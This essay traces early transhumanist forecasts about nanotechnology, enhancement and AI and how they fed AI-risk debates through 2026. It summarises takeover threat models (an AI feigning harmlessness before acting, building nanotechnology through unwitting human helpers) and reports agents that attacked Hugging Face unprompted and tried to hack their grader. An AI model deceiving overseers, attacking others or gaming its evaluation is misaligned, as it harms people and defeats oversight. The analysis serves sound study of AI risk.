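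Yudkowsky was also wrong about how people would build AI. He wrote that it would take a great deal of brilliant programming and was "not a matter of a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". The companies that built the AI systems of the 2020s relied on fairly simple learning methods, huge amounts of data and a lot of hardware. Bostrom came closer in 1998, when he favored learning over hand-written knowledge, but he doubted that backpropagation would be enough, and it is still the standard way to train these systems. Yudkowsky correctly guessed one of the first big markets. He called source code "the natural domain of AI" and thought the technology would first pay for itself by helping programmers.

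### The 2008 survey and Ord's estimates

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held its Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford and asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
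| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Respondents rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as the joint most likely causes of extinction. For AI, their median probability was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests they thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. They thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely to cause a limited disaster. They rated extinction from a nanotechnology accident a tenth as likely as extinction from nanotechnology weapons, much as Drexler and Bostrom had argued.

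Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people answered. They also left out blank answers, although they recognised that some blanks might have meant zero. Counting those blanks as zeros could make a median much lower. For example, if 30 people answered a question with a median of 5 per cent, and another 20 left it blank because they thought the risk was nil, the median of all 50 would fall between the fifth and sixth lowest of the 30 answers, which could easily be below 1 per cent.

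A larger problem is that people who travel to a conference on global catastrophe probably worry about it more than most experts do. They had also just heard vivid accounts of disasters, which can make such events seem more likely. The survey is good evidence that this community took nanotechnology as seriously as AI in 2008, but weak evidence about the actual risks.

Some participants wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology, AI and cognitive enhancement, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would get these technologies first.

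*The Future of Humanity* (2009) collected earlier estimates that have the same selection problem. Bostrom suspected that people who think the threats to humanity are severe are more likely to write books about them. The philosopher John Leslie had given a 30 per cent chance that humanity would not survive the next five centuries. The astronomer Martin Rees thought the odds of getting through the twenty-first century were no better than even, though he meant civilisation, not the species. Bostrom described his own 25 per cent from 2002 as a figure for this century, a limit he had not originally stated.

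Covid-19 may have been the kind of natural pandemic included in the 2008 survey. It killed well over a million people, but whether its origin was natural is still disputed.

Toby Ord, who had worked with Bostrom at the institute, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years was 1 in 6. He put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human interests, at 1 in 10. His estimates were 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology, so any risk from it had to fall under other human-made risks (1 in 50) or unforeseen ones (1 in 30).

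Ord's total of about 17 per cent is close to the survey's 19 per cent, but AI, which was level with nanotechnology weapons in the 2008 survey, made up more than half of Ord's total in 2020. The comparison is rough because Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, and his period ends 20 years later. Ord was also one person from the same circle, so his estimates reflect how opinion there had changed and do not independently confirm that the new view was more accurate.

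### How far nanotechnology has got

Nobody has built an assembler, but the first step on Drexler's route has gone well. He expected engineers to start by designing proteins that fold predictably, and in 2003 David Baker's laboratory in Seattle made one with a shape unknown in nature. Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. The other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for an AI system that predicts how natural proteins fold.

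Designers have since moved on to proteins that move or catalyze reactions. In 2022 Baker's group made protein axles and rotors that fit together, though only random thermal motion moves the rotor between positions. In 2025 the group reported enzymes designed from scratch that break one kind of chemical bond in several steps, as natural enzymes do. They were much better catalysts than earlier designs but generally slower than natural enzymes.

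DNA is even easier to build with, because its strands pair up by simple rules. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand into almost any flat shape by adding a few hundred short ones, a method called DNA origami. Groups in Munich later used DNA to build a tiny rotary motor and an arm that swings in an electric field. These parts are large and floppy compared with the rigid machinery in *Nanosystems*, and they work in water.

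Other researchers move atoms directly. In 2016 a team in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by arranging chlorine atoms on a copper surface, at about −196°C. Australian physicists have placed single phosphorus atoms in silicon to make experimental electronic devices. These methods are atomically precise but slow, and mostly limited to flat patterns with a few kinds of atom. Drexler's replicator of a billion atoms was supposed to copy itself in 1,000 seconds, but a microscope that placed one atom every second without a mistake would need about 32 years to place that many.

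An assembler would have to combine abilities that these methods achieve separately, if at all: the programmability of DNA, enzymes' control over chemical reactions and the precision of the microscope, in a stiff machine that builds solid objects in three dimensions. It would also have to make its own parts, or at least parts for similar machines. Apart from machines that use a ribosome or other natural enzymes, no laboratory has shown a molecular machine that carries out a long series of different building reactions in whatever order a programmer chooses.

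The nearest things to nanobots in ordinary use are medical, such as the particles that deliver messenger RNA in Covid vaccines. *The slow road to digital matter*, a post on the nanotechnology blog *Soft Machines*, traces these particles back to research on targeted cancer drugs. They assemble themselves, much as parts of cells do, and owe little to Drexler's designs. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, the science writer Philip Ball treats nanotechnology's unmet promises as a reason to distrust similar claims from Silicon Valley now. His warning about salesmanship is fair, but one technology's failure to arrive on time is weak evidence about a different technology.

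### Embryos, implants and brain maps

Parents can now buy a weak form of the enhancement that Shulman and Bostrom analysed in 2014. In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported on undercover recordings in which staff at an American company, Heliospect, offered to rank embryos by predicted IQ and other traits. Heliospect charged up to $50,000 to rank 100 embryos, and staff claimed that choosing the best of ten would add more than six IQ points on average. In 2025 another American company, Nucleus, began selling a cheaper service for about $6,000.

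Under the standard formula, gaining six IQ points by choosing among ten embryos requires a genetic score that explains about 13 per cent of the variation in IQ, three times as much as the score in the 2019 study of Greek men. Companies with more data might have achieved this. It is less clear that a score works as well between siblings as it does in the general population. Families with different genes also tend to have different homes and schools, so part of what a score predicts in the general population may be the effect of upbringing. If so, the score would be less useful for choosing between embryos from one couple, which would share an upbringing. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European people in the original data.

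Nobody has yet followed children who were selected as embryos for intelligence into adulthood, so the companies that sell this selection have no direct test of their claims. In 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised clinics not to offer embryo selection based on polygenic scores yet, even for disease.

Editing embryos could have larger effects, because parents would no longer be limited to the variants they carry. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and later went to prison. In 2025 at least two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they would research heritable editing to prevent disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million. American law prevents the drug regulator from considering applications for clinical trials of heritable editing, and editing can still cause unintended changes to DNA. Intelligence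 would be particularly hard to edit for, because it depends on thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect.

Repeated selection in a laboratory is still not possible. In 2025 researchers in Oregon made human eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and making them discard half their chromosomes. Only about 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and those that did had abnormal chromosomes.

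Brain implants for paralysed people have improved a great deal. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, implanted its first patient in 2024 and had implanted 12 by September 2025. Also in 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. These devices restore lost abilities, but no implant makes a healthy person cleverer, so Bostrom's doubts about them look sound so far.

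Ordinary tools have had much wider effects. In 1993 Vinge listed wireless access to computers and the internet among his projects for intelligence amplification, and billions of people now have both on their phones. For some years, the human-computer chess teams he proposed beat the best programs playing alone, but the programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds very little. Chess is a simple case, but it shows that a machine can overtake a team of human and machine.

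Brain emulation has made more progress than its low profile suggests. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their plan in 2008, biologists had mapped the full nervous system of only one animal, the roundworm. In 2024 FlyWire, a large international group, published a map of all 139,255 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain and about 50 million connections between them. In 2025 another project, MICrONS, mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, after recording the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched films.

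A wiring map of a fly's brain is also enough for a crude simulation. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour and used the map to work out how strongly each affected the others. Their model correctly predicted which neurons would respond to the taste of sugar and which would make the fly extend its mouthparts. Many neuroscientists would have expected less from wiring alone, but the model does not learn, and predicting a few reflexes is far short of copying a particular fly. A human brain also has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

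### What AI can do, and what the measures leave out

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives an estimate of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2026 METR reported an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about eight doublings in three years. Most of the tasks involve software, and a 50% success rate is a low standard for important work. METR also warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short.

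Scores can also depend on the software around a model. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's features for managing long sessions.

Research is harder to score than games. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that the agents were worse at judging what counts as a good result than at running experiments.

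Whether a program can pass as human depends heavily on the rules of the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. For their bet, Kurzweil and Kapor had agreed on two-hour interviews with each participant, which give a judge far more chances to detect a machine.

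The definition of success may also change before 2030. *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of a book by Adam Becker, observes that people once assumed an artificial general intelligence would have agency and some kind of consciousness, whereas Silicon Valley now tends to define it by the economically useful work it can do. Older writers usually set a stricter standard. Bostrom's 1997 standard for superintelligence included wisdom and social skills. No AI system had met that standard by October 2026, so Vinge's and Bostrom's forecasts remain open, even if someone claims success under an easier definition.

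### Which went fastest, and whether AI helped the others

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to come first, then more rational adults, then AI, then enhanced children and uploads. On present evidence, he was right that AI would come before enhanced children and uploads, but he was wrong to put nanotechnology and more rational adults before AI. Kurzweil also expected nanotechnology before AI. Vinge expected intelligence amplification to be easier than AI, which now looks wrong unless phones and search engines count as amplification. Bostrom's 2014 judgement that AI was the most likely route to superintelligence has held up best, but by then he could see the early results of deep learning.

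Part of the explanation is that companies were already making faster chips for games, phones and data centres, and AI researchers could use them without having to persuade anyone that human-level AI was possible. An assembler would have needed its own long programme of experiments, with little to sell before it worked. Some features on a modern chip are only nanometres across, but manufacturers make them with light, chemicals and plasma, so AI did not have to wait for Drexler's machines.

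AI has sped up protein design. In 2023 Baker's group introduced RFdiffusion, which generates new proteins much as AI image generators produce pictures. When the group tested proteins designed to bind to particular targets, about 19 per cent worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of its earlier methods. A laboratory could now test a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. This is a modest version of the loop in *Engines of Creation*, in which better design software brings the first molecular machines closer.

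In brain mapping, neural networks traced most of the fly's neurons from millions of microscope images, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting the mistakes. Neural networks also turn brain signals into speech. Embryo selection has benefited much less from AI, because its scores depend mainly on genetic data from hundreds of thousands of people and use fairly simple statistics.

The early writers had predicted something much stronger. Bostrom thought it plausible that superhuman AI would *quickly* lead to molecular nanotechnology. Nobody has tested this, since no AI is yet superhuman in the sense he meant. In *Why won't nanotech kill us all?*, an online discussion, one commenter remarks that nanotechnology has moved much more slowly than the people who feared it expected. Another agrees, but asks whether AI-assisted research might still make it practical. That is possible, but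 even with RFdiffusion, four out of five of those designs failed, and the researchers had to make and test the proteins to find out which ones.

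## How the early arguments were reused in the AI debate, 2014–2026

Nanotechnology and human enhancement received less attention than AI in this period, but writers on AI risk kept using the earlier arguments about them. They still debated whether AI would produce nanotechnology, whether making people smarter could be an alternative to building smarter machines, whether defences could be developed before weapons, and whether delay was itself dangerous. Several of these arguments now supported nearly the opposite conclusions from those they had supported in 2002.

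### Nanotechnology as an AI's weapon

In 2002, Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI would soon lead to molecular nanotechnology was a reason for building AI first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he used the same link to explain how a badly designed AI might take power. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8* divide his scenario into four stages: researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, it becomes the main cause of its own improvement, it makes plans while pretending to be harmless, and it acts openly. Bostrom gave nanotechnology as one example of what the AI might use in the last stage.

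Yudkowsky made the example more prominent in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He imagined an AI that gets people to make simple molecular devices without knowing their purpose, then uses them to build better ones until it no longer needs human industry. He called this plan a "lower bound", reasoning that if a person who has read *Nanosystems* can think of it, a far more intelligent system could think of one at least as good.

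That reasoning is valid only if the plan would work. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) examined the chemistry and doubted that it would. Freitas and Merkle had started a project in the early 2000s to build a factory from diamond-like materials, and hoped to sell working versions by 2030. Nearly all the work was theoretical. In one of their group's papers, a tool was meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and let go. The calculations showed that pulling the atoms back off the surface would take less energy than leaving them there. In simulations, a tool containing germanium failed four times out of five, and one containing silicon failed every time. Two tools that touched could also fuse. These results, from supporters' own calculations, fit Smalley's earlier "sticky fingers" objection. A later paper claimed that the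 germanium tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

Only one laboratory, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, tried the experiments. It spent ten months on diamond, got a few poor images of the surface and switched to silicon, where it had more success. Without good images, nobody could have told whether a tool had put its atoms in the right place. On this evidence, titotal guessed that factories like Drexler's were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

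Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting AI, replied that the rate of human research was irrelevant. He asked instead what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, and guessed that they had about a 50 per cent chance of building something like a very powerful nanofactory, though probably not from diamond. According to titotal, the bottleneck was experiments. An AI that relied on human technicians would have to work at their pace, and one that wanted to replace them would first need an automated laboratory, which would take years to build. Kokotajlo thought a laboratory might take a year or two with a whole country's help. But, as titotal pointed out, an AI that a country already obeyed would need nanotechnology much less.

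Yudkowsky answered that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" machines, because the word "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of a known way to build with diamond. The change in wording makes his claim easier to defend but weaker. Another commenter, Muireall, observed that most of the supposed advantage of diamond-like machines comes from their stiffness, which lets them place atoms reliably. Floppier machines would work more like living cells, making frequent errors and needing constant repair.

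The more common reply is that AI could be dangerous without nanotechnology, and titotal never claimed to have refuted AI risk as a whole. Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) describes people gradually handing over decisions to systems that pursue the wrong goals, until they can no longer take back control. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by sheer numbers. He estimated that the computers needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Hanson had made the same argument about copied workers, but with uploads instead of AI.

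The reply is right about whether AI is dangerous, but nanotechnology affects how much warning people would get. An AI without nanotechnology would need power stations, chip factories and people to run them, probably for years, so it would have to hide its intentions for longer or win a more ordinary conflict. Someone who accepts titotal's criticism can still fear AI, but has less reason to expect a sudden defeat that nobody sees coming.

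### Drexler's many services

The machines in Yudkowsky's scenario came from Drexler's work, but Drexler disagreed with its picture of a single AI pursuing its own plan. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services. One service might design circuits, another might translate documents, and others might develop new services. Each would do a limited task with limited time and resources. Together they could do everything people expected from a superintelligence, without any single system needing long-term goals of its own.

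In Drexler's later version of Good's intelligence explosion, people speed up AI research by automating it one task at a time, and no machine has to redesign itself. He had imagined automated engineers in similar terms in 1986, and both times he hoped that people could stay safe by having different systems check one another's work.

Richard Ngo and other critics replied that agents would often be more useful than separate services. A company's owner may prefer one system that runs the whole business to a hundred services that wait for instructions. Training one system on many tasks may also work better than training a separate system for each, because skills carry over between tasks.

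Developments since 2019 have partly supported both sides. Companies sell AI as a service and use some systems to check others. But they mostly built these services on a few general models, then gave the models tools and longer tasks, which made them more like agents. Drexler's argument also depended on separate systems not working together against their users. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the agents behaved like a devoted collective, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system grading them. Using many agents gives little protection if they share the same faults, as copies of one model are likely to.

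### Cleverer people before cleverer machines

In 2014 Bostrom expected human enhancement to matter mainly because smarter scientists would build AI sooner. Yudkowsky and some of his associates came to hope that enhancement could instead let people put off building AI until they knew how to do it safely.

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He wanted to exempt systems trained only on problems in biology, if this did not complicate the ban. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for a ban at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online supplement explained why making humans smarter would help. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) described the idea as having a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" help the world through the transition. He also noted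 that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, did more to work out how amplification might happen. In 2023 he argued that human-level AI might well be decades away, so people should also work on plans that take decades. In 2024 he reviewed the possible methods, from brain implants to editing the genes of adults. He later helped start the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic engineering of embryos. He wanted many people to gain far more ability than the few IQ points that embryo screening now offers.

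The most obvious objection to this plan is that it is too slow. A girl conceived in 2030 would be 25 in 2055. In December 2023, two other writers, under the names GeneSmith and kman, proposed avoiding this delay by editing the brain cells of adults. But nobody knows how to deliver thousands of edits safely to most of a person's neurons, and many of the genes that affect intelligence probably have most of their effect while the brain is growing. So the plan depends either on AI progress being slow anyway or on governments keeping up a ban for a generation. Drexler had doubted in 1986 that any government could do that.

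It is also uncertain whether enhancement would make AI safer. Selecting or editing for very high genetic scores might fail or cause unexpected illnesses. MIRI worried in 2013 that extra talent would help people build AI more than it helped them control it. A long ban would address this concern while it lasted, but enhanced people might also be better at evading the ban. Yudkowsky hopes they would be clever enough to recognise when a plan for controlling AI was going to fail. But as Persson and Savulescu warned, clever people will not necessarily use their intelligence for the common good.

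The plan would also give great responsibility to a small, unelected group, much like the "rather sinister elite" that Vinge feared. It also strengthens Habermas's objection, because a child whose parents or government enhanced her to solve the problem of AI may feel that others have already chosen her career. Benson-Tilsen has defended a principle of "genomic liberty", under which parents, not the state, would make most genetic choices. This is a good safeguard against official eugenics, but parents who are free to choose may care more about having healthy, happy children than about raising AI researchers.

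Amplification is therefore a poor answer for anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years. It makes more sense as insurance in case AI takes much longer, and most of the benefits of better health and intelligence would not depend on whether the plan for AI succeeded.

### Defence first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development had little political influence at first. It reached more people through Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum whose donations had helped to fund MIRI. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Buterin responded to enthusiasts who wanted all technology to advance faster. He suggested "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration, and argued that people should build vaccines, air filters, secure software and better ways to check whether information is true.

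Unlike Bostrom in 2002, Buterin wanted defences that would make surveillance and powerful authorities less necessary. One of his examples was Switzerland, whose mountains had helped its people stay independent. He was also less enthusiastic than Bostrom about superintelligence as a protective technology, and thought people might do better to merge with computers through brain implants. This brought human enhancement back into the argument as a way for humans to keep up with AI.

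Buterin emphasised speeding up defence much more than slowing offence. That makes the idea popular with engineers, who can start work without anyone's permission. But faster defences may not help enough if dangerous AI arrives first. He accepted this in a January 2025 follow-up and suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

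In 2022 the academics Jonas Sandbrink and Hamish Hobbs, with colleagues including Anders Sandberg, tried to make the principle more exact by distinguishing three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from another technology. Safety technologies, such as gun locks, change the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as body armour, protect people without changing it. Substitutes provide a similar benefit with less danger. In these terms, Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence amplification partly as a substitute for AI.

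It is often hard to tell in advance which technologies belong on the list. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for training AI from human judgements, which they hoped would make systems safer. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT helpful enough to attract millions of users, which brought far more money into AI. The method probably made the models better behaved, but it also sped up the race to develop AI.

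Even when everyone knows what a tool does, its effect can depend on how much people use it. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that greater investment by both sides may help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose that a program has ten security flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each have the same independent chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. The defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has a probability of

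1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

If *p* is 10 per cent, the attacker succeeds 61 per cent of the time. If better tools raise *p* to 50 per cent for both sides, the attacker succeeds 94 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, the defender has repaired nearly every flaw, and the attacker succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but an AI tool for finding flaws could similarly increase the risk of a successful attack in one year and reduce it a few years later. Differential development is still good advice for clear cases, such as air filters, but applying it to AI requires forecasts that few people can make reliably.

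### What delay costs

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence built by 2005 or 2010, but by 2025 he wanted a worldwide ban on it. Others asked for less; in an open letter in March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute proposed a six-month pause on training the most powerful models.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom builds a series of models on the reason for haste he had accepted in 2014, the interests of people already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient could die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a successful superintelligence to cure ageing and most disease.

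In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* can be as high as 97 per cent. Most of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

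A more realistic model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of disaster starts at *p*₀ and falls continuously at a rate *r*. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or at once if this is negative. The formula gives these delays:

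| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting gains little if safety research is very slow, and only a short wait is needed if it is very fast. This argument has much the same structure as the old one for developing machine intelligence before nanotechnology, but here the danger that accumulates each year is ordinary death.

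The formula also gives the level of risk at which, in the model, launch should no longer be delayed. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, that level is about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of research would raise a person's chance of living to see a safe launch by about as much as another year of ordinary deaths would lower it. If safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, the level is 69 per cent.

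Most people would not bet their lives on a coin toss for a doubled lifespan, and when Bostrom allows for this, the best delay becomes somewhat longer. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after the first system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then study that system directly. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full use.

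Better medicine could justify a longer wait for safer AI. If people knew that treatments would cut deaths by 90 per cent in five years' time, they could wait 50 years with about as many deaths as in a ten-year wait at current death rates. On this view, people should develop life extension before superintelligence, if they can do so without AI's help.

In the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be worth taking for humanity as a whole. Binder also noticed that selfish people who wanted to live long enough to benefit would accept more risk. That is a reason to worry about who makes the decision, since a sick or elderly leader has a personal reason to launch AGI early.

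The main objection to Bostrom's models is that they leave out everyone not yet born. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he had calculated that, for someone who counts future people equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He had planned to analyse timing from that point of view too, but told readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he might never do so. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), called this a convenient way to publish a reckless conclusion without taking responsibility for it. He also complained that Bostrom had not mentioned consent, and wanted a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk.

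In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the interests of existing people as the only standard, but thought it worth working out what they imply because they might be part of a better view. That is reasonable, and the paper is explicit about this limitation, but its result depends on considering only existing people. Even by that standard, the models show what would lengthen the average life, not what people would agree to. Many would refuse a 19 per cent chance of everyone dying, including their children, even if accepting it lengthened the average life.

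Delay has other disadvantages that do not depend on curing ageing. In the paper, Bostrom repeats his old argument that superintelligence could protect people from other technologies, with engineered diseases and weaker AI systems now among the main dangers. He also lists ways a pause might go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, move the work to armies or less careful countries, let faster chips accumulate so that progress is more sudden when it resumes, or become permanent. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but he does not estimate how likely most of them are.

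Yudkowsky and Soares's plan would be especially harmful by this reckoning. At the current death rate, about 1.6 billion people would die in the 25 years it would take an enhanced generation to grow up. Superintelligence would save many of them only if it arrived early in that period and worked as intended, which Yudkowsky and Soares think extremely unlikely.

In September 2026, Amodei took a position between theirs and the case for full speed. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. By 2026 he wanted to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, limits agreed among democratic countries and eventually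 a global agreement. This resembles Bostrom's advice to pause late, except that Amodei thought the models of 2026 were already good enough to learn from.

In November, Amodei still rejected a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might get ahead. He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much better model to develop the next one. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei had not said whether he would support a pause that included every country. The question matters because fear of losing to China, which is an argument against stopping alone, would not apply to a pause that China had joined and others could verify.

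Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted governments to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He thought it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. Bostrom's formula gives this view some support, although he used it to argue against long delays. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay for people already alive is about nine years, several times longer than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

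## How historians and critics explain the influence of the early writers

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Amodei disagreed in 2026 about how long to delay superintelligence, but all three used ideas that members of a small mailing list had discussed in the 1990s. Some historians attribute this influence to skilful promotion, and others emphasise a change in how transhumanists described their aims. The harshest critics trace the transhumanist movement back to eugenics.

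Historians and critics also mean different things by influence. It can mean that members of the network gained jobs, money and powerful friends, that outsiders took up its concepts, such as existential risk, or that companies and governments adopted its priorities, above all the belief that AI deserves more attention than other dangers. Evidence of one kind of influence is often weak evidence of the others.

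### Promoting a technology nobody could build

In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian Patrick McCray combined "visionary" and "engineer" to describe people who imagine a future transformed by technology, do some of the engineering themselves and promote the result to the public. He drew on archives, interviews and enthusiasts' magazines and newsletters. His main examples were Drexler and the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed large colonies in space. Drexler worked with O'Neill as a student in the 1970s, when many people feared that the Earth was running out of resources. O'Neill used calculations, popular writing and a loyal group of supporters in his campaign, and Drexler later relied on the same things in his own.

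This explains a good deal about how nanotechnology won public interest and government money, but less about AI. Yudkowsky also used a plan, an institute and an annual conference to promote a machine that nobody could build, but neither he nor Bostrom did much engineering. If promotion were enough, nanotechnology should have done better, since Drexler's institute was 14 years older than Yudkowsky's.

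### From expansion to existential risk

In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021), the political theorist Apolline Taillandier compared transhumanists' libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of posthuman life. These ranged from revolutionary change, to gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement, to preserving intelligence and civilisation by preventing disaster. In a companion article, *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, she studied mainly American sources on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence from the 1960s onwards, and again found several distinct ideas of how posthumans would come about.

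The change from expansion to threat did happen, but the two concerns overlapped. Drexler was designing sealed laboratories two years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Bostrom still hoped for expansion when he began writing about threats, because failing to become posthuman was itself a catastrophe under his 2002 definition.

In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier (2024) traced transhumanism from the 1920s to the present, using published writings, UNESCO's digitised records, the archive of the Extropians list and the papers of the futurist F. M. Esfandiary (later FM-2030). They found that the movement's politics shifted from socialism to liberalism and its centre from Britain to the United States. Haldane and Bernal focused mainly on biology, and later transhumanists also took up computing and AI.

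Bell and Taillandier's history suggests why governments found Bostrom more useful than the Extropians. Max More rejected formal political organisations, including libertarian parties. His co-founder Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, proposed a community in international waters that no state would control. Bostrom wanted states and companies to coordinate, listen to experts and keep dangerous technologies in check, which officials could act on more easily than proposals to do away with government. Bell and Taillandier criticise Bostrom for imagining enormous changes in technology while leaving the existing political order largely in place.

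Simon Beard and Émile Torres's 2020 history of existential risk studies divides the field into three waves. The earliest researchers were openly transhumanist. Later ones came to the subject through effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A more recent group draws on disaster research, environmental science and public policy. On this account, the field kept growing after many of its members no longer shared its founders' transhumanist hopes.

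Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community recruits and persuades people. They argued that its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. For example, a student might discover the subject on a forum, win a prize for an essay about it, and get advice on finding a job writing papers that other students will read. This helps explain how a small group kept growing, although most successful academic fields recruit people in similar ways.

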